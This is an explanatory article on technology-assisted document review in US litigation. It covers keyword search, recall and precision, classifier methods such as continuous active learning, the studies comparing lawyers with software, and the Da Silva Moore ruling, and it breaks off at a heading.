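# Validating and overseeing AI in legal practice: lessons from technology-assisted document review

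## What is document review, and how does software do it?

Document review is the stage of a lawsuit when lawyers go through a client's files and decide which ones the other side is entitled to see. It is part of discovery, the period before trial in which each side can demand evidence from the other. One lawyer can read everything in a small case in a few days, but the files in a large case run to millions of emails, chat messages and attachments, and software now does much of the sorting. This is usually called technology-assisted review, or TAR. People decide on some of the documents, and a program learns from those decisions how to sort or rank the rest. US courts have allowed it since 2012. More recently, large language models have begun to do the same job from written instructions, and several courts and authors count that as TAR too.

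### Requests, rules and the party that searches

Discovery of documents begins when the requesting party lists the categories of documents it wants, such as every message about the failure of a particular pump. The producing party searches its own files and hands over the documents that fall within those categories. Lawyers call these documents responsive.

Three of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern the exchange in US federal courts. Rule 34 lets a party demand documents and electronically stored information from another party. Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to nonprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. Rule 26(g) requires a signature on every discovery response. By signing, the signer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the response follows the rules and is not unreasonable for the case.

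Privilege mainly covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. The producing party may withhold these even when they are responsive, so a reviewer must decide at least whether each document is responsive and whether it is privileged. The rule lists six considerations for judging proportionality, including the amount of money at stake, the parties' resources, and whether the burden of the search outweighs its likely benefit. A party therefore doesn't have to find every responsive document, but it must make a search that is reasonable for the case.

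The party producing the documents runs the search, even though it may have something to hide. The usual justification is that it knows its own files. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026), three of whose five authors work for the review-software vendor Relativity, traces this principle to the Sedona Conference, a legal research group whose guidance courts often cite. In 2021, a New York federal court said that the producing party is best placed to choose its methods "so long as they are reasonable." Letting the opponent search the files directly would also expose privileged and irrelevant ones.

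The incentive problem remains, because in an adversarial setting the reviewer may have little reason to conduct the best possible search, as Cormack and Grossman (2015) observe in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*. Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer, developed one of the main TAR methods, so they have a stake in how people compare it with others. But this point is hard to dispute, since the requesting party sees only the documents it receives and can't check what was left out.

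### Reading everything, and searching for words

In linear review, the traditional method, people open the documents one after another and code each as responsive or not, privileged or not, and perhaps confidential. First-pass reviewers, often lawyers on short contracts, do most of this work. A more senior lawyer re-reads a portion of the documents and corrects the coding, but nobody checks the first reviewer's decision on the great majority of them.

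That reading is expensive. *Where the Money Goes* (2012), by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of RAND, a US research institute, collected figures on 57 cases from eight very large companies. The median shares of the cost of producing electronic documents were about 73% for review, 19% for processing the files into a usable form and 8% for collecting them. The companies had agreed to take part, and Pace and Zakaras warn against generalizing from these figures. Lawyers still cite the 73%, partly because so little other data is public. One of the few later figures comes from *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*, a Kansas case. Ahmadia and colleagues report that the bill for a collection of 322,524 documents in that case was about $792,000 from start to finish.

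People also cannot simply read faster. The highest claimed review speeds that RAND found were about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds per document. A trained speed reader can read about 600 words in that time and understands about half of the text.

Hardly anyone reads the whole collection. *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2018) describes how lawyers first narrow it by custodian (the employee whose files they are), by date, and by search terms they expect responsive documents to contain. Reviewers read only the documents that remain, and unresponsive ones still often outnumber responsive ones by ten to one. Parties that check the quality of a review also tend to check only these remaining documents, which makes little sense if the aim is to find the responsive documents in the whole collection.

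*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) is the classic study of how much a word search can miss. It examined a working database of just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit with an IBM search program called STAIRS. The two principal defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the program turned these into searches, sent the lawyers the results, and revised the searches as often as the lawyers liked. The search for each request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

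Blair and Maron then drew random samples from the parts of the unretrieved database they thought most likely to contain relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that their searches had not retrieved them. For the 40 requests measured this way (the other 11 were used to check the method), the searches found 20% of the relevant documents on average. The best search found 79% and the worst 3%. Because the samples covered only the promising parts of the database, these figures are upper limits.

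The searches missed documents because people used different words for the same thing, or didn't name it at all. Some wrote of an "incident" or a "difficulty" rather than an "accident," and those who might have been to blame tended to write of an "unfortunate situation." The minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. The lawyers knew one device as "trap correction," but it appeared elsewhere as the "wire warp," the "shunt correction system," the "Roman circle method" and, in the city where engineers had tested it, the "air truck." Blair and Maron spent more than forty hours at the terminal tracing these names, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

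They also calculated how requiring more words affects a search. A single common word could bring up more than 10,000 documents, so searchers added words that a document also had to contain. Suppose a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of a word and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. The chance of a match is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Adding a second word with chances of 50% and 60% lowers the chance of matching on both to about 13%. With five words, and 70% for all ten chances, it is under 3%. The calculation treats the words as independent, which is too pessimistic for documents on the same subject, and real searchers pool the results of many searches. But it is right that each added word narrows the results partly by excluding relevant documents.

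The low recall was not clearly the searchers' fault. When Blair and Maron let a lawyer take over the terminal for five of the requests, average recall rose from 10.7% to 15.2%, a difference too small on five requests to mean much. The software was not unusually poor either. The information scientist Gerard Salton, whose own earlier and much smaller tests had favored full-text search, criticized how STAIRS weighted words, yet Salton (1986) called it state of the art. The study covered only one database in one lawsuit, so the 20% figure can't be assumed for keyword search in general. The gap between that 20% and the 75% that experienced lawyers were willing to sign off on is more likely to apply elsewhere.

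### Four ways to count

Those lawyers had no way to notice the gap, because about four in five of the documents that the paralegals sent them were relevant and each search looked like a success. They could see the search's precision, but they needed to know its recall. A table of counts shows the difference, using an example collection from EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019). The collection has 200,000 documents, of which 20,000 are responsive, and the review's target is to find 80% of those. Suppose that the review marks 25,000 documents as responsive and 16,000 of them actually are.

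| | Actually responsive | Actually not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 16,000 | 9,000 | 25,000 |
| Discard set | 4,000 | 171,000 | 175,000 |
| Whole collection | 20,000 | 180,000 | 200,000 |

- **Richness** is the share of the collection that is responsive: 20,000 of 200,000, or 10%. Some authors call it prevalence.
- **Recall** is the share of all responsive documents that the review found: 16,000 of 20,000, or 80%.
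- **Precision** is the share of the marked documents that really are responsive: 16,000 of 25,000, or 64%.
- **Elusion** is the share of the discard set, the documents that the review put aside, that is in fact responsive: 4,000 of 175,000, or about 2.3%.

Elusion is the easiest of these measures to misread. This review missed a fifth of the relevant documents, yet its elusion was only 2.3%. In a collection with a richness of 1%, a review that found no relevant documents would have an elusion of 1%.

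In a real case, nobody knows the numbers in the middle columns. Parties estimate them by having people code random samples, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size. "Actually" here means according to whoever coded the sample, preferably a subject-matter expert, the lawyer who knows the case well. Another competent lawyer would have coded some of the documents differently.

### How a program turns words into a score

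Keyword search fails when people cannot predict which words will matter. A text classifier gets those words from documents that people have already coded. It works in two stages, which EDRM/Duke Law call feature extraction and supervised learning.

In feature extraction, the program turns each document into a list of numbers. The version that Cormack and Grossman built in 2015 drops words that occur only once in the collection and very common words such as "the." It cuts the rest to their stems, so that "failed" and "failing" count as one word, and then gives each word in each document a weight. In a standard form of the scheme they used, the weight is (1 + log *f*) × log(*N*/*n*), where *f* is how often the word occurs in the document, *N* is the number of documents in the collection, and *n* is the number that contain the word. The second factor gives rare words more weight. In a collection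 of 200,000 documents, it is about 9.2 for a word found in 20 documents and 0.7 for a word found in half of them. Finally, the program scales the weights so that a long document does not score highly just for being long.

Learning comes next. The program looks for a coefficient for each word, positive if the word tends to occur in documents that reviewers coded responsive and negative if it tends to occur in the others. A document's score is a sum:

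score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Here each *x* is the weight of a word in the document, each *w* is the coefficient the program has learned for that word, and *b* is a constant. If a short email contains "pump" (weight 0.6, coefficient 2.0), "incident" (0.5 and 1.5) and "lunch" (0.3 and −1.0), and *b* is −0.5, the score is 1.2 + 0.75 − 0.3 − 0.5, or 1.15. Logistic regression, a common type of classifier, converts this score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)), which gives 0.76. Some products would display that as 76 on a scale from 0 to 100.

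Classifiers differ in how they choose the coefficients. Logistic regression picks those that make the reviewers' actual decisions most probable, while a support vector machine picks those that leave the widest gap between the responsive and unresponsive examples. Both are in commercial use. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2024) describes a large Irish lawsuit in which two reviews covered the same documents, one using each type of classifier.

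A classifier of the kind just described doesn't understand what an email means, or even use the order of its words. It can learn that "unfortunate situation" is a sign of responsiveness without anyone having thought of the phrase, provided reviewers have coded some documents that contain it. If no coded document mentions the "air truck," a memo about it will rank highly only if its other words are signs of responsiveness. Photographs, recordings and sheets of bare figures contain little or nothing that such a program can use, so people have to deal with them separately. For everything else, the results depend heavily on which documents people code, and the main procedures differ in how those documents are chosen.

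### TAR 1.0: train, test, then apply

In the older procedure, which vendors sell as TAR 1.0, people train and test the classifier, then stop training it and run it over the whole collection.

Work usually starts with the control set, a random sample used only for testing. EDRM/Duke Law put its typical size at 400 to 2,000 documents. A lawyer who knows the case should code these documents, because their coding is the standard for every later measurement. The sample also gives a first estimate of richness.

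Next the lawyer, or a small team, codes a training set, typically another 400 to 2,000 documents. They can choose the documents themselves, draw them at random, or let the program select them, in which case it usually selects those whose classification is least certain. Lawyers who choose their own examples may cover only five of the ten requests, while random selection finds few responsive documents when richness is low. According to the guidelines, fifteen reviewers may well train the program less consistently than two lead attorneys.

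The program trains on these decisions and scores the control set, and someone compares its scores with the lawyer's coding. If the program can still improve, the team codes another batch and repeats the cycle. Training ends when another round no longer helps much.

The party must then choose a cut-off score. Suppose a control set of 1,000 documents contains 100 responsive ones, and the 80th-highest score among those 100 is 42. If the party sets the cut-off at 42, it can expect to capture roughly 80% of the responsive documents in the whole collection, subject to sampling error. The program then scores the whole collection, and the cut-off divides it in two.

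The guidelines point out that even a badly trained classifier can reach 80% recall, because the party can keep lowering the cut-off until it does. But with poor training, more unresponsive documents end up above the cut-off, and someone has to read them or the other side receives them.

In TAR 1.0, an expert or a few senior people read the control and training sets. First-pass reviewers normally read the documents above the cut-off before a party produces them, though the party may choose to produce them unread. Nobody reads the documents below the cut-off, except those that fell into a training set or a test sample.

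The procedure works poorly when richness is very low. At 1% richness, a control set of 1,000 documents contains about ten responsive ones, far too few to set a cut-off with any confidence. The control set also stops representing the task if the client finds another batch of files or the judge widens the request, and the team may then have to start a new one.

### Continuous active learning: read the top, retrain, repeat

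Continuous active learning, or CAL, does away with the separate training stage. Vendors sell it as TAR 2.0. The 2015 version by Cormack and Grossman leaves very little for the user to set:

1. Find one responsive document with an ordinary search, or write an artificial one from the text of the request.
2. Add 100 random documents and label them, for the moment, as not responsive.
3. Train the classifier on all of these, then take the 100 out again.
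4. Give reviewers the highest-scoring documents that they have not yet read: one in the first round, and about a tenth more in each later round, rounded up.
5. Add the reviewers' decisions to the training set and return to step 2.
6. Stop when the reviewers have found enough.

The provisional label in step 2 is nearly always right in most collections, because nearly all of their documents are unresponsive. Any wrong label is temporary, because each round uses a new hundred documents. The search in step 1 finds one document without excluding any others, unlike the searches that lawyers use to shrink a collection.

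Step 6 takes judgment. Grossman and Cormack recommend a simple rule: stop when the reviewers have coded 1,000 more documents as unresponsive than as responsive. Early on, most of the top-ranked documents are responsive. As fewer responsive documents remain, the reviewers read more unresponsive ones, and the unresponsive total eventually passes the responsive total. In the collection of 200,000 documents, a review that had found 16,000 responsive documents would stop after about 33,000 readings. Other teams estimate at the outset how many responsive documents there are and stop when they have found about that many, or stop when the program is turning up very few.

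Under CAL, first-pass reviewers read every document that the other side will receive, plus the unresponsive ones they come across. Their decisions about these documents also provide all of the software's training. No one has read the documents that remain when the reviewers stop.

Specialists disagree about whether reading the highest-ranked documents first is the best way to train a classifier. In simulations on public test collections and four real legal matters, Grossman and Cormack found that CAL reached higher recall than TAR 1.0 methods for the same amount of reading. *Empirical Evaluations of Active Learning Strategies in Legal Document Review* (2019) concluded that active learning may suit the start of a review better than the whole review. EDRM/Duke Law take no position but note that CAL may need more reading when richness is high.

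This disagreement is partly about what work to minimize. If people are going to read every document before it goes out, reading those most likely to be relevant first wastes almost no effort. But if the goal is to train a good classifier with as little coding as possible, the top-ranked documents are poor training examples, because the program already classifies most of them correctly. Ahmadia and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which reviewing the likeliest documents first finds the important ones sooner, but starting with the doubtful ones may train the classifier faster.

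### S-CAL: learning from a fixed sample

However CAL is tuned, reviewers must read every responsive document they find, so the work grows with the number of responsive documents. For example, the internal files of the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt contain 1.4 million documents. If 7.3% of them were responsive, the same share as in a subset that researchers have studied, about 100,000 would be responsive, and the stopping rule would require some 200,000 readings.

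Cormack and Grossman (2016) proposed a way around this in *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*. They called it scalable CAL, or S-CAL, and later patented it. The program draws a large random sample from the collection and runs something like CAL inside it. In each round it takes the highest-scoring batch of documents from the sample, but reviewers read only a random few of them. If the batch holds 500 documents and reviewers find that 20 of the 50 they read are responsive, the program estimates that the batch contains 200 responsive documents. After each round, the program sets the whole batch aside, retrains, and moves on to the next, until the sample runs out.

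The program adds the batch estimates together to estimate roughly how many responsive documents the sample holds and how far down the ranking they lie. It can then estimate richness and the recall and precision to expect at any cut-off. The party chooses a cut-off, and the classifier labels the whole collection. The amount of reading grows only with the logarithm of the sample's size, and it can stay fixed for larger collections because they don't require larger samples.

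Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, fixed first-pass review at 2,000 decisions in a recent trial on 45,004 of the Mallinckrodt documents. They put the computing time for training and running S-CAL on all 1.4 million documents at eight seconds on ordinary hardware, after up to an hour to turn the text into numbers. First-pass reviewers would read 2,000 documents, and nobody would read the rest, including those the party handed over, unless the party decided otherwise.

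### Who makes the final decision

Cormack and Grossman call a review filtered when a document goes to the other side only if the software selects it and a reviewer then codes it responsive. In an unfiltered review, the software's label is final. TAR 1.0 can be used either way. CAL is normally filtered, since people have read each selected document by the time the review ends. S-CAL is designed for unfiltered use. A review in which a language model labels the documents can be either type.

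The choice substantially affects recall, because in a filtered review a responsive document must be selected by the program and then recognized by a person, and the recall rates of the two stages multiply. Grossman and Cormack give the example of *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, an early TAR case in Virginia, where the producing party reported an estimated 81% recall for the software's selection alone. Reviewers then read the selected documents, and an independent assessment suggested that they recognized about 70% of the responsive ones, which gives 57% recall for the whole review. Reviewers also missed responsive documents in the Mallinckrodt data. First-pass reviewers there rejected 34% of the documents that the subject-matter expert considered responsive, so no software could have raised the recall of a filtered review much above 66% by the expert's standard. Recall figures from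 filtered and unfiltered reviews are therefore not comparable, even when both come from the same program and the same files.

Unfiltered review avoids the second loss because nobody checks the marked documents before they are produced. In the table above, the opponent would receive all 25,000 marked documents, including the 9,000 that nobody had asked for. Some of those may hold trade secrets or personal details. Privileged documents are a worry with or without filtering, and many parties check for them separately, however the software has classified them for responsiveness. EDRM/Duke Law also advise parties to consider asking for an order under Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Such an order lets a party keep its privilege after producing a privileged document, but the other side may already have read the document.

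## Did software review documents as well as lawyers did?

In the 2000s many lawyers assumed that a review was close to perfect if someone had read every document, and they expected software to match that standard. The Sedona Conference called this assumption a myth in 2007, though it thought the choice between people and software was still open to debate. Two studies, published in 2010 and 2011, then compared human and software review directly, and courts that approved TAR from 2012 on cited both studies.

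### Repeating a $13.6 million review

*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) started from a review that lawyers had already finished. The US Justice Department had demanded documents from the phone company Verizon while examining its purchase of a rival, MCI. A team of 225 attorneys spent about four months reviewing 1.6 million items, working sixteen hours a day, seven days a week, and Verizon handed over 176,440 of them. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 a document.

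About two years later, two new teams, each with five experienced reviewers, coded the same random sample of 5,000 documents without seeing the original decisions. Two vendors also ran their software over all 1.8 million documents that were still usable. Roitblat and colleagues reasoned that the law already treated manual review as reasonable, so software would be reasonable too if it reproduced the original decisions as well as a fresh manual review did. They did not claim to know which documents were truly responsive.

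Simple agreement with the original lawyers was a weak measure of review quality because most of it concerned documents that both sides had rejected. Team A made the same decision as the original lawyers on 76% of the sample and Team B on 72%, while the two software systems, C and D, agreed with them on about 83% of the whole collection. But the original lawyers had marked only 488 of the 5,000 sampled documents as responsive, so a person who rejected the entire sample unread would have agreed with them 90% of the time.

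Overlap is the number of documents both reviewers marked responsive, divided by the number that at least one of them did. It is a stricter measure because it ignores the documents both rejected. If two reviewers each mark 100 documents responsive, with 67 in common, they have marked 133 different documents between them. Their overlap is 67/133, or about 0.50. Reviewers who always agree have an overlap of 1.

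Team A marked 1,209 documents responsive, and only 238 of them were among the original lawyers' 488. Together, the two reviews marked 1,459 different documents, so their overlap was 238 out of 1,459, or 0.16. Team B's overlap with the original review was also 0.16. The new teams' overlap with each other was higher, at 0.28, but they still disagreed about most of the documents either one had marked. The table treats the original decisions as correct.

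| | Share marked responsive | Recall | Precision | Overlap with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 24.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 0.16 |
| Team B | 28.8% | 53.9% | 18.3% | 0.16 |
| System C | 16.0% | 45.8% | 27.1% | 0.21 |
| System D | 16.9% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 0.23 |

The software found about as many of the documents marked by the original lawyers as the new teams did, and it marked fewer others. It's hard to say how much of this was skill, because the new teams marked more than twice as many documents as the original lawyers had and may have read the request more broadly. Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and one of the study's authors, settled the new teams' disagreements. One of the vendors then used the resulting coding to help classify the documents, so Oot's rulings couldn't serve as an independent test of the software.

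Oot's rulings can still be used to test the two teams, as Grossman and Cormack (2011) did in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*. They counted a document as responsive if both teams had marked it responsive or if Oot had ruled that it was. Under this standard, Team A's recall rose from 49% to 77% and its precision from 20% to 61%, although none of its decisions had changed. The choice of standard mattered far more than the difference between people and software, so they considered that comparison inconclusive.

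### The TREC 2009 Legal Track

Grossman and Cormack wanted a better standard, and found one in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual research exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. From 2006 to 2011 it had a Legal Track for testing ways to search for evidence. The 2009 exercise used 569,034 emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, along with a made-up securities fraud complaint and seven requests for documents. Eleven teams took part, and Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, describe how it worked:

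1. A senior lawyer, the topic authority, decided what each request covered. Teams could question this person for up to ten hours.
2. Each team submitted the documents that it considered responsive, using any mix of software and human reading.
3. The organizers drew a sample of roughly 7,000 documents for each request, and first-pass reviewers coded it from written guidelines. Most were law students for some requests and employees of professional review firms for others.
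4. The teams saw this coding and could appeal any decision, giving their reasons in writing. The topic authority's ruling was final, and decisions that nobody appealed stood.
5. The organizers used the corrected sample to estimate each team's recall and precision.

TREC had designed all this to compare the teams. Grossman and Cormack realized that the first-pass coding was itself a manual review, which they could score against the same corrected sample. No one had read the whole collection, so they used the samples to estimate how well the reviewers would have done on all of it.

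For TAR, they used five submissions. Four came from a University of Waterloo team that Cormack led. Its members searched for examples, trained a program that Cormack had first developed to filter spam, and read the documents it ranked highest, at about three seconds each. They read every document they submitted and spent about 30 hours on each request. The fifth submission came from H5, a San Francisco search company, and did not use the kind of machine learning described earlier. H5's staff read 20,000 documents and wrote many narrow queries, each meant to find a few documents precisely. Both teams relied heavily on human judgment, but they read on average only 1.9% of the collection per request.

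| Request | Richness | First-pass reviewers | Manual recall / precision | TAR recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 0.3% | Mostly law students | 76% / 5% | 78% / 91% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 0.7% | Mostly law students | 80% / 27% | 67% / 88% |
| Financial forecasts | 0.3% | Professionals | 25% / 13% | 87% / 69% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 0.6% | Professionals | 37% / 26% | 76% / 84% |
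| Football and gambling | 1.5% | Professionals | 79% / 89% | 76% / 91% |
| Average | | | 59% / 32% | 77% / 85% |

The difference in average recall was not statistically significant. The difference in precision was, by a wide margin.

Low richness helps explain why the manual precision was so poor. Suppose that 0.3% of a collection is responsive, and a reviewer finds three-quarters of those documents but wrongly marks 4% of everything else. Even with that low error rate, precision is only about 5%, because unresponsive documents far outnumber responsive ones. The TAR teams never opened most of the unresponsive documents, so they had fewer chances to make this mistake. The estimates also magnified mistakes, because each sampled message could represent many others. For the request about prepaid deals, each sampled message that no team had selected stood for nearly 300 others in the collection.

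### How fair was the comparison?

The comparison covered only five requests about one company, and Grossman and Cormack openly said they had picked two of the eleven teams because those seemed most likely to beat manual review. They wanted to refute the claim that reading every document is always the best method, which takes only a few good counterexamples. To account for having picked likely winners, they multiplied their p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce such results, by eleven, the number of teams. The precision result remained statistically significant by a wide margin. This correction accounts for luck in choosing a team, but doesn't show how well another team would do.

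Grossman and Cormack were also close to the work they were judging. Cormack had a role at Waterloo, and Grossman was the topic authority for the request about destroying documents, which H5 took on. H5 used more than half of its ten hours with her, and she made the final rulings on its appeals. Bruce Hedin, a coordinator of the track, worked for H5, though its team communicated with him about TREC only through channels open to everyone.

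The appeals are a more serious problem. H5 appealed 234 of its 240 disagreements with the first-pass reviewers and won 85% of these appeals. Waterloo appealed between 56% and 95% of its disagreements, depending on the request, and won between 82% and 98%. Nobody argued for the first-pass reviewers, and the topic authority knew which decisions a team disputed and why. Across all teams, those that appealed more of their disagreements improved their scores more, with a correlation of 0.86. Hedin and colleagues point out that a team that understood the request well would both search and appeal well, so the correlation does not prove that appeals created the advantage.

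Grossman and Cormack replied that the process had, if anything, favored the manual reviewers. The teams had overlooked some of the reviewers' errors, which were then scored as correct. The reviewers' guidelines also named particular transactions and companies that the teams had to discover themselves. And the reviewers worked on samples with a higher share of responsive documents than the full collection, where boredom would probably have made them miss more. These points are reasonable, but the appeals still weren't blind. Grossman and Cormack have since taken a hard line on blinding themselves, and *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) compares assessors who can tell which answer someone expects to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic by reading its questioner's body language.

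William Webber, an information retrieval researcher, re-analyzed the first-pass coding and argued that individual reviewers varied so much that their average was a poor guide to what a well-run manual review could achieve. In an extreme case from TREC's own records, one reviewer working on the prepaid deals marked 64% of a batch responsive, when the average for the other batches was 9%. The reviewer had apparently been looking for documents on all seven subjects, including football, and the organizers threw the batch out. A supervisor in a real review would probably have noticed and had someone code it again. Professional reviewers did as well as Waterloo on the football request, which was easy to understand, but very badly on financial forecasts. Manual review can work, but it was unreliable on these requests.

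Later evidence makes it easier to judge whether TAR needs an expert team. TREC's Total Recall Track, held in 2015 and 2016, included a version of continuous active learning that ran without human adjustments. Teams submitted documents to a server, which immediately returned a label taken from earlier coding. They could add their own searches and judgments, but according to Grossman and Cormack, none consistently achieved higher recall than the automatic program for the same amount of reading. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) reports that in 2016 the automatic program scored 0.71 at the point where recall and precision are equal, while two efforts with human help scored 0.67 and 0.51. The program was Cormack and Grossman's own. Because the server always returned the official label, the track tested how well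 software chooses documents without accounting for the mistakes people make when they read them.

### Reviewers who disagree, even with themselves

All these comparisons need someone to decide which documents are responsive, and competent people disagree. The two reviewers mentioned earlier each marked 100 documents and had 67 in common. If one reviewer's decisions are the standard, the other has 67% recall and 67% precision. The scores are the same with the roles swapped, although neither reviewer is necessarily worse. In general, if two reviewers mark equally many documents and their overlap is *J*, each scores 2*J*/(1 + *J*) against the other.

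In 2000, Ellen Voorhees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology compared three sets of decisions by professional assessors on the same documents. Any two sets overlapped by 0.42 to 0.49. She concluded that about 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper limit for a search system, since people agree with one another only that well. Grossman and Cormack estimate that taking the majority vote of three experts might raise both figures to about 75%. Lawyers also disagree with one another. Barnett and Godjevac, who worked for the software company Autonomy, had seven groups of reviewers code the same documents. All seven agreed that 34% were not responsive and that 9% were, but they disagreed about the other 57%.

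A review could therefore be excellent and still score 65%. An imperfect standard can show which of two reviews is better, provided it is independent of both. If it isn't, the scores partly measure how well a review reproduces the standard's mistakes. The two TREC teams scored above Voorhees's limit. Their work may have been very good, but they had also learned what counted as responsive from the same person who later ruled on their appeals. A review team should do this in practice, since it works for the senior lawyer on the case, but it makes 77% recall at TREC hard to compare with 77% measured by an outsider.

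Some of the disagreement is plain error. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 responsive documents from the document destruction and football requests that the professional reviewers had missed. They judged that 65% were responsive on any reasonable reading, including an email whose author wrote "I'll be shredding 'till 11am." Another 31%, such as automatic warnings to delete messages from a full mailbox, were responsive under the guidelines. Only 4% were debatable. Grossman and Cormack made these judgments themselves. They also looked only at documents that H5 or Waterloo had found and the topic authority had confirmed, so borderline cases were probably rarer than usual. Even so, rejecting the shredding email was a mistake, and closer supervision might have caught it.

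Even a single expert can judge the same documents inconsistently. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) examined decisions by Roger Christman, the Virginia state archivist who had classified 401,960 emails from Governor Tim Kaine's administration. He first picked out emails under a legal hold related to Virginia Tech, then separated archival records from the rest, then decided which records the public could see. More than two years later, he coded a sample of 2,798 again without seeing his earlier decisions. His two rounds overlapped by 0.81 for the legal hold, 0.60 for archival records and 0.64 for public access. By the formula above, an overlap of 0.60 corresponds to about 75% recall and precision when one of his rounds is measured against the other.

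Christman then looked a third time at the 901 documents on which he had contradicted himself, again blind, and Cormack and Grossman used the outcome as their standard. They also simulated a continuous active learning review in which his original decisions trained the software. Grossman and Cormack report similar recall for the two reviews, 89% to 97% for his original and 90% to 96% for the simulation. Precision was significantly higher in the statistical sense with the software, at 80% to 96% compared with 75% to 91% for Christman alone, and he would have read far fewer emails. This is a cleaner test than TREC's because he judged the documents blind. But it tested only one, unusually consistent, person, and any habit he kept through all three rounds counted as correct.

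### What courts could conclude in 2012

When courts began to approve TAR, they already had good evidence against treating manual review as the standard, although the archivist study and the Total Recall Track did not yet exist. A new team could not reproduce Verizon's $13.6 million review, and professional reviewers at TREC had missed most of the responsive documents on two of three requests. These results made it hard to argue that a production was complete just because lawyers had read everything, or that software had to be perfect before a party could use it.

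The evidence for software was much narrower, because the best came from five reviews by two skilled teams. Grossman and Cormack warned in 2011 that not all technology-assisted reviews are equal, and they later complained that vendors used their results to promote unrelated products. One vendor, Roitblat's company OrcaTec, cited the 2011 article as scientific support for predictive coding, but Grossman and Cormack wrote that its tool bore no resemblance to the methods they had tested.

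The other TREC 2009 results gave reason for caution. Of the 24 submissions, 15 scored between 2% and 43% on F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low whenever either one is low. On the request about destroying documents, the professional reviewers had only 37% recall and 26% precision, and two of the three teams using software did worse on both measures.

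## How did courts come to accept machine review?

Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in the federal trial court in Manhattan, issued the first published court opinion approving TAR in February 2012. Magistrate judges handle much of the pretrial work in US federal cases, and a district judge can overrule them. In the opinion, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012), he recalls that he had published a magazine article in favor of the software in October 2011. Many lawyers seemed to be waiting for a judge to approve it first, and he told them to rely on the article until one did. That November, another judge sent him a discrimination case with about three million emails to search. At the first hearing, he joked about how pleased the defense lawyers must have been to learn that he would be handling it.

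### The protocol in *Da Silva Moore*

Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its US public relations subsidiary, MSL. They alleged that the company paid and promoted women less than men and discriminated against them when it reorganized. The plaintiffs had accepted that MSL could use TAR, but the two sides disagreed about whose emails it should cover, how MSL would train it and when the review could stop. In a footnote, Peck corrected some bloggers who had reported that he ordered the parties to use TAR.

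MSL wanted to read and produce only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents. At an estimated $5 each, this would cost $200,000, on top of about $350,000 it had already spent or expected to spend. Peck called the proposal a "pig in a poke" because nobody could yet tell how many important documents would rank below the first 40,000. He said the cut-off would have to depend on the results as well as the cost.

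The protocol that he approved was a form of TAR 1.0:

1. MSL's lawyers coded a random sample of 2,399 emails, as a baseline for measuring recall and precision and as a first set of training examples.
2. They added examples from their own keyword and other searches, and 4,000 documents that contained keywords suggested by the plaintiffs.
3. The software ranked the whole collection. The lawyers coded at least 500 of the documents it suggested, and it learned from their decisions. They would do this seven times, or fewer if a round changed the number of documents predicted to be relevant by less than 5% and turned up no new ones likely to be highly relevant.
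4. MSL would then code another random sample of 2,399 documents, this time from the discard set.
5. Once the parties or the court had settled any objections to that result, MSL would read every document that the software predicted to be relevant and produce those that were relevant and not privileged.

The sample size comes from a standard formula for estimating a percentage to within two points with 95% confidence. It hardly changes with the size of the collection.

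Senior attorneys coded the initial training documents. MSL also agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it coded during training and in the final check, including the irrelevant ones. The plaintiffs could then dispute the coding. Peck said he might order another round, "or two or five or 500," if the software was still "doing weird things" after seven.

Peck gave five reasons for approving TAR in this case. The parties had agreed to it, there were over three million documents, MSL's process was transparent, and the rules called for discovery to be cost-effective and proportional. The other reason, and the only one about how well the software worked, was that TAR was better than keyword search or reading everything. For this he relied on the studies by Roitblat and colleagues and by Grossman and Cormack, and wrote that statistics "clearly show" computerized searches to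 be at least as accurate as manual review.

That was too strong. Peck did quote Grossman and Cormack's warning that such reviews vary, but neither of the two teams they studied had used MSL's software, Recommind's Axcelerate, so their results were only indirect evidence about it. His case against keywords was better, because the word "training" alone appeared in 165,208 of the documents, which would have cost over $800,000 to read at MSL's figure of $5 each.

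### The plaintiffs' objections

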